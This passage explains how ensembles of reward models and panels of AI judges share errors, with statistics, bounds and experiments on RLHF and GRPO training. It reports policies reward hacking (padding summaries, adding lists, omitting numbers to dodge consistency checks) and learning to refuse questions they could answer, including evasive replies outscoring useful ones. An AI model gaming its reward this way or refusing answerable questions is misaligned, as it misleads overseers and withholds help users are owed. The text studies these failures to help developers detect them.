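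Every ensemble of those smallest models also led to reward hacking. When the researchers lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 in PPO on summaries, the grader's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with the mean of a finetune ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter models, the scores rose, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with almost the same score. But the grader was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, as the grader.

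Training on a pretrain ensemble did not prevent five changes in what the policies wrote. In the comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses contained lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble as a whole. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post, although raters had only slightly preferred either. A third task rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. The policy made them shorter and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to contradict the article.

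Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy moves far from the training data. Suppose five reward models have learned to give 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra hundred words. A response that is a thousand words too long gains 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 across the members. Under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the reward would keep rising until the response was 16,000 words too long.

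### What averaging leaves behind

A larger ensemble does not remove errors that all its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure: as the ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score performs more and more like one trained on the procedure's average reward model. Reward hacking disappears in the limit if that average equals the true reward, but if the average overrates long answers, the policy still learns to write them.

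Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error remains. They treat a judge's score as the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error that varies between responses. The constant does not affect which response to a prompt ranks highest. If J judges' errors each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then

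variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, assuming the judges have the same constant for each prompt. Averaging the scores removes the part of the error that shows up as disagreement and leaves the rest. The two parts add up to σ².

Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average error is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. With n independent judges it would be 1/n, so the panel's effective number of judges is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In general, the effective number for J judges with pairwise error correlation ρ is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

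| Judges, correlation 0.5 | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

No number of such judges can bring the variance below 0.5.

Low disagreement between judges can be a bad sign. Five judges with uncorrelated errors have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and their average has an error variance of 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected disagreement drops to 0.08 but the error variance rises to 0.92, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

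Judges from different developers can have strongly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Afrin and Shihab report an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models from seven families, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The effective number of votes alone does not predict that figure, and Afrin and Shihab cite a proof that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail at once.

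### Why the scores cannot identify the shared part

Suppose five judges all give a brief answer 1 point and a padded version of it 3 points. They would give the same scores whether the padding improves the answer by two points or adds nothing and all five overrate the padded version by two.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone cannot separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If we add an amount h to a response's true quality and subtract h from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic calculated from them. The value of h can differ between responses, as long as it averages zero over the candidates for a prompt. Adding more judges would not help if they might share the error too. To separate quality from shared error, the developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the panel or an assumption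 about what shared errors look like.

Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by discarding the responses on which judges disagree. The remaining responses include those that every judge confidently overrates. Removing the difficult cases can therefore increase the proportion of shared errors in the data.

### How search increases the error

A small shared error matters more when a policy searches for high scores. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose the panel picks the highest-scoring of K responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the constant for the prompt, the panel overrates its choice on average by at most

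√(2v · log K).

On average, the chosen response is worse than the best of the K responses by at most twice that amount. The table gives the limit on overrating for judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

| Judges | 16 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 2.63 |

Going from one judge to five lowers the limit by 23%, and adding more judges, however many, lowers it by at most another 9%. Searching through more responses raises the limit slowly but without bound.

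These limits are higher than the errors that usually occur. In the earlier example with sixteen responses and one reward model, the average overrating was 1.25 points, about half the limit. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search. The average overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

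The proof requires that errors average zero over the candidates for a prompt and that their tails be no heavier than a normal distribution's. Knowing the variance does not establish the tail condition, because errors with a modest variance can still include rare, very large ones. The limits also apply when each new response depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet both conditions given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can easily violate these conditions. For example, once a policy has learned that longer answers score higher, the shared error on its next answers is positive on average. Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover such training.

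### Using two outside measures of quality

A single outside measure, such as a stronger judge that is not on the panel, gives a biased estimate of the shared error. If the outside judge underrates a response by one point, every panel member appears to overrate it by one point, so random errors in the outside measure look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel.

Two outside measures can correct for this. Let e be the panel's average error on a response, and let n₁ and n₂ be the errors of the two measures. Subtracting each measure from the panel's score gives e − n₁ and e − n₂, apart from the prompt's constant. If the three errors are independent and average zero, the average of the product

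(e − n₁) · (e − n₂)

equals the variance of e, because all the other terms cancel. In a simulation with four judges, the true variance was 0.625. A single outside measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two such measures gave 0.62.

The estimate is reliable only if the errors are independent. Suppose the five judges with a correlation of 0.5 share one error with a variance of 0.5, and both outside measures have the same error in full. The shared error then cancels from both differences, and the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0.6. A developer who checked a panel of language models against two more language models could wrongly conclude that the shared error was almost gone. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

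### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured correlated errors in five reward models from three families, using a sixth model from another family as the reference. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 responses to 200 test prompts. Because their errors were correlated, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using the panel instead of a single reward model reduced the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 points for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Some of the apparent correlation may come from the reference model's own errors, since the study used only one.

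A second audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. The researchers tried all 31 possible panels of the five reward models. On average, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The method of combining scores made little difference. When choosing among 32 answers per problem, the panel picked a correct one for 12 of the 120 test problems using the plain average, and for 13 using either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement. The best single reward model did so for 9. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the audit had little power to distinguish between the methods.

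They also tried to guarantee a limit on the error of the chosen answer, using the exact check and a reward model as the two outside measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was 0.61. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

Good outside measures are even harder to find for open-ended requests. Two reward models from different families ranked answers to mathematics problems somewhat similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank the responses in opposite orders. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts, and we cannot tell which from their scores.

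### Judges that share a doubt

Judges can also agree on rejecting good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs of 750 questions each. They used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%.

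The judges were five open models, similar in size to the policies, that could not see the correct answers. Each gave a probability that an answer was right. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5 accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. To teach them to say "I don't know", the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers. For Llama, this took a threshold of 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so that answer received no reward.

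In a separate test before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 out of 270 former states and all 65 present-day states. After training with this strict judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so the training had changed whether Llama answered but left its knowledge almost intact.

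The reward may explain why a moderate difference in acceptance became nearly a rule for the policies. At the strict threshold, four of the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of the policies' right answers about former states, and between 54% and 92% of those about present-day states. Answering becomes worthwhile at 50%, which lies between these ranges. If a policy learns one habit for each kind of question, it will therefore do best to refuse questions about former states and answer those about present-day states. This is only part of the explanation, because a rule based on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges.

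### The effect of twelve verdicts

Among the 750 training questions, Llama had correctly answered only 12 that asked for the capital of a former state, and the strict judge had rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the list from Qwen3.5 at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. It refused far more in each of the three runs with the answers rejected than in any of the three with them accepted.

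When the other verdicts were strict, fewer rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most of the capitals. With a list copied from another judge at the 35% cut, Llama refused 31% of the capitals when none of the 12 answers was rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were.

A developer watching the usual figures would have missed the loss. In the experiment with lenient verdicts, Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions when the 12 answers were accepted and 6% when they were rejected, so the policy that had given up most of the capitals refused slightly fewer questions overall. The usual figures would also have missed the effect of live judges, which mainly changed which questions the policies refused. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 answers they had known per hundred questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at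 the same overall rate of refusal.

Besides right answers about former states, the judges rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

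A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. On questions from the same dataset, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. The majority was better than any single judge at separating right answers from wrong ones, but with a threshold strict enough to accept only 35% of answers, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12. The table compares the majority vote with other sources of reward. True reward is 100 if every answer is right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

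| Source of the reward | Former-state capitals refused, Qwen2.5 | Former-state capitals refused, Llama | True reward, Qwen2.5 | True reward, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, strict threshold | 82% | 98% | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Majority of five judges, strict threshold | 85% | 95% | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5 judge shown the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 72.6 | 85.9 |
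| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0% | 0% | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| Policy's own majority answer | 9% | 11% | 71.2 | 82.9 |

Wrong approvals spread much less. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised individual wrong answers that didn't help on other questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, however, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's errors seem to spread when they follow a pattern that the policy can recognise, such as the subject of a question or the form of an answer. The lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are such patterns.

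### Thresholds and subtracted penalties

A high threshold is a harsh form of pessimism, because it gives an answer that is probably right the same reward as one that is certainly wrong. With a threshold of 0.98, "Rome" earned nothing. If the policy had received the judge's probability as its reward, "Rome" would have earned 0.96, or 0.76 after a penalty of 0.2, and both are above the 0.5 for "I don't know".

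A penalty for disagreement should do even less harm here. If five judges give "Rome" probabilities between 0.94 and 0.97, they hardly disagree, so the penalty is tiny. The damage came from turning the judges' small, shared doubt into a rejection.

An uncertainty penalty can still do harm if it is larger for useful answers than for evasive ones. An evasive answer such as "please consult a professional" looks much the same on every subject, so a reward model may score it with little uncertainty. Suppose it scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, while a useful answer on an unusual subject scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8. Subtracting the uncertainty once leaves the useful answer ahead, 1.2 to 0.9, but subtracting it twice puts the evasive answer ahead, 0.8 to 0.4. GRPO makes this reversal matter more because it can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. Developers who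 subtract a penalty therefore still have reason to check whether the policy has become evasive on some subjects.

Yue and Vance did not test subtracted penalties, and their results cover only short factual answers. They considered a second experiment in which policies could refuse open-ended requests, but did not train any policies for it because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on particular subjects.

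One tested alternative to a strict threshold kept the threshold at 0.5 and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. It also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the size of the reward would matter. Policies trained this way lost no more of the former-state capitals than policies trained with an answer key and the same rewards. But the judge still accepted many wrong answers. With Qwen3.5 as the judge, Qwen2.5 answered 33% of test questions wrongly, compared with 16% when it trained with the answer key. Only one of the four combinations of judge and policy came close to the answer key. A judge of this size had to be strict to teach a policy when to say "I don't know", and that strictness caused the lost categories.

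### Judges with different origins

Choosing judges with different origins reduces shared error but does not remove it. Separately pretrained reward models did better than models that shared their pretraining, but the separately pretrained models all still rewarded lists and long summaries. Yue and Vance's judges came from different developers and still doubted the same capitals. Different models may have learned from similar text and preference data. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measuring how far the judges' errors correlate on the policy's own responses, instead of assuming that judges from different developers err independently.

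Ensemble members that share most of a network have less room to disagree, because they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined an ensemble of five members, built on one shared network, that predicts a walking robot's movements. Predictions with more disagreement generally had larger errors, but the errors were larger than the disagreement implied, even for predictions one step ahead. An ensemble of reward heads on a frozen network has the same limitation.

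Another robotics study describes a case where even separate members would probably not help. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it, then made the simulated floor slippery. The prediction error rose to 2.8 times its previous level, while the models' disagreement fell by 23%. None of the models used the block's responses to earlier pushes, so none could detect the change. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal it, because that difference doubled. The equivalent for a reward model is to compare its scores with new verdicts.

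### Outside checks

The table of capitals gives the strongest evidence for outside checks. The answer key, a judge that could see the correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all preserved the capitals almost completely, but none of them used a strict threshold. When the judge that could see the correct answers had a threshold so strict that it accepted only 35% of answers, Llama refused about 73% of the former-state capitals. Better information helped largely because it let the judge be lenient without accepting many wrong answers.

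An answer key can also contain a shared error. On one of the three datasets, the key was a short list of accepted wordings, and it rejected 37 to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. These rejections occurred across all kinds of question, so the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions, and Qwen2.5 refused every question in four of six runs.

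The policy's majority answer is a cheaper source of reward. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. They treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and dataset, the true reward averaged only 0.2 points lower than when training with the answer key. This method avoids a judge's low confidence on whole subjects, but it rewards any mistake the policy makes consistently. For Qwen2.5 on one dataset, answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, and the trained policy ended up 3.4 points behind. Choosing a safe cut-off therefore still requires some correct labels.

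Developers can look for shared doubts before training. Yue and Vance suggest taking the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. For Llama, ranking the kinds of question by this count agreed moderately with the later refusals at the strict thresholds, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50, but the correlation was only 0.14 at the more lenient threshold. The count can also miss a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, capitals had a low rejection rate overall because most of the questions were about familiar countries.

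### New judgements of the trained policy's responses

Flaws such as long summaries become common only after training, so checks on the starting model's responses can miss them. To catch them, raters would have to judge the trained policy's current responses. Christiano and colleagues found that new comparisons of an agent's current play prevented some failures in Atari games. The studies of shared error described here did not test this remedy for language models. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, found the five changes in their policies by hand but did not retrain the reward models on new comparisons.

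Raters should judge at least some responses chosen at random. If a developer selects only responses with high disagreement, the selection will tend to exclude the errors that all the judges share. A random sample of 60 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one with a flaw that affects 5% of responses. Rare subjects need a larger sample. Questions about the capitals of former states made up 2.3% of the training set in the experiments by Yue and Vance, so 130 random questions would include about three of them. Three refusals are easy to dismiss as ordinary caution, so it helps to group the results by subject and compare them with the starting model's answers to the same questions.

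New judgements correct a shared error only if the raters don't make the same mistake. In the warfarin question, for example, more verdicts from laypeople may only reinforce an error that one pharmacist would catch.
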